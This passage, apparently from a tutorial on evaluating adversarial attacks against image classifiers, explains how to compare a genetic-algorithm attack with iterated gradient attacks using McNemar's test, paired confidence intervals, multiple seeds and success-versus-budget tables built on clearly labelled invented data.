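| Iterated attack succeeds | 955 | 30 | 985 |
| Iterated attack fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

The iterated attack's lead of 20 pairs could be real or due to the choice of images. McNemar's test, which is designed for two methods tried on the same cases, can help to decide. It ignores the 955 pairs that both attacks solved and the five that neither solved, since these don't favour either attack. If the attacks were equally good, each of the other 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

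χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

where b and c are the numbers of pairs that only one of the attacks solved. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the iterated attack's lead is probably real. This applies only to this model, budget and limit on passes.

The size of the lead also needs a confidence interval. For a single success rate p on n pairs, the usual 95% interval is approximately

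p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 96.5% ± 1.1 points for the genetic algorithm and 98.5% ± 0.8 points for the iterated attack. For the difference between them, the paired version is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 2.0 ± 1.2 points. The iterated attack is therefore ahead by somewhere between 0.8 and 3.2 points.

With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 3 to 1, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance more than half the time. An experiment of that size, like Wang and colleagues', can detect only large differences in success rate.

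The simple interval fails when the observed success rate is 100%, because its width is then zero. By an exact calculation, 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate as low as 96.4%. For 1,000 out of 1,000, which GenAttack achieved on MNIST, the lower limit is 99.6%.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, which is why the example uses one target per image. If an experimenter attacks all nine targets for each image, the results are likely to be related, and the interval should come from resampling whole images. Treating related results as independent can make an experiment look far more precise than it is. For instance, Nesmachnow and Toutouh's 1.5 million generated digits came from only 30 runs per digit for each fitness function.

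### What the totals leave out

A paper that reports only the totals, 985 and 965, gives readers too little information to reconstruct the table. The genetic algorithm might have failed on all 15 pairs that the iterated attack missed, or it might have solved all of them:

| Invented data with the same totals | Solved only by the iterated attack | Solved only by the genetic algorithm | Solved by at least one | McNemar's χ² |
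|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 20 | 0 | 985 | 20 |
| Worked example | 30 | 10 | 995 | 10 |
| No shared failures | 35 | 15 | 1,000 | 8 |

In the worked example, at least one attack solves 995 pairs, a count called the union, so at least 99.5% of pairs have an adversarial image within the budget.

A larger union doesn't prove that genetic search added anything unique, because rerunning the iterated attack from new starting points might also have solved some of its 15 failures. To measure the genetic algorithm's contribution, the experimenter should compare the union with the iterated attack's results with the same amount of extra computation.

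The ten pairs that only the genetic algorithm solved could be a sign of masked gradients. Suppose the experimenter retries them with smaller steps and the logit margin, and the iterated attack solves eight. That would suggest that the attack first failed because of poor settings rather than masked gradients. The main table should still show 985, because the experimenter chose the extra attempts after seeing the results and made no similar attempts with the genetic algorithm.

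### Several seeds

The experimenter runs the genetic algorithm with five random seeds and gets 965, 961, 968, 963 and 968 successes. The table above uses the first seed, which was chosen before any of the runs. The standard deviation is about three successes, or 0.3 points, so randomness in the search affects the result less here than the choice of pairs.

The five runs don't provide 5,000 independent pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would shrink the interval from ±1.1 points to ±0.5, even though results on a new set of images could vary just as much as before. Counting a pair as solved if any of the five seeds solved it is fair only if the iterated attack also gets five attempts and the compute total includes every attempt.

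### Success against budget and cost

Comparing the attacks only at ε = 0.05 would hide the effect of a generous budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting complementary curves for an attack's effectiveness and efficiency. Guo and colleagues judge black-box attacks by success rate, number of queries and size of perturbation together. The next table continues the invented example. Its medians are for ε = 0.05 and include failed attacks.

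| Attack (invented data) | Success at ε = 0.014 | Success at ε = 0.03 | Success at ε = 0.05 | Median forward passes | Median backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31% | 38% | 33% | 2 | 1 |
| Iterated gradient-sign | 52% | 93% | 98.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 9% | 71% | 96.5% | 806 | 0 |
| Random search | 11% | 73% | 95.8% | 655 | 0 |

The genetic algorithm is two points behind the iterated attack at 0.05, but 43 points behind at 0.014. Its 9% success rate at the smaller budget could mean that 10,000 queries are too few or that the search gets stuck. Plotting success against the number of queries would help distinguish these explanations. If the curve is still rising at 10,000 queries, more queries would help, while a flat curve suggests a problem with the search or its settings.

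Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for iterated attacks. They say that on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps when each step moves a pixel by one level, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They see little reason to stop a white-box attack at 100 steps, because an attacker who can run 100 can usually run 1,000.

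Comparing the genetic algorithm with the random search tests whether its population is useful. At ε = 0.05, the genetic algorithm solves 965 pairs and the random search solves 958. If the genetic algorithm alone solves 22 pairs and the random search alone solves 15, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time. That would not be good evidence that the population raises the success rate, and the random search has a lower median query count. Without this comparison, an experimenter might have credited crossover with a result that simple mutation and selection could achieve.

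### Matching the comparison to the question

| Question | What to compare | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack is faster for someone with the weights? | FGSM, an iterated attack and a genetic algorithm on the same pairs and hardware | Success against forward and backward passes, with running time |
| How robust is the classifier in the worst case? | The union of several strong, different attacks, with no limit on access | The share of pairs that no attack solved at each ε, as an upper bound on robustness |
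| How much risk comes from letting users see the scores? | A genetic algorithm, random search and gradient estimation, using scores only | Success against queries, including failures |
| Does the classifier mask its gradients? | A well-tuned iterated attack and a gradient-free attack at the same ε | The pairs that only the gradient-free attack solved, and what happened when the iterated attack retried them |
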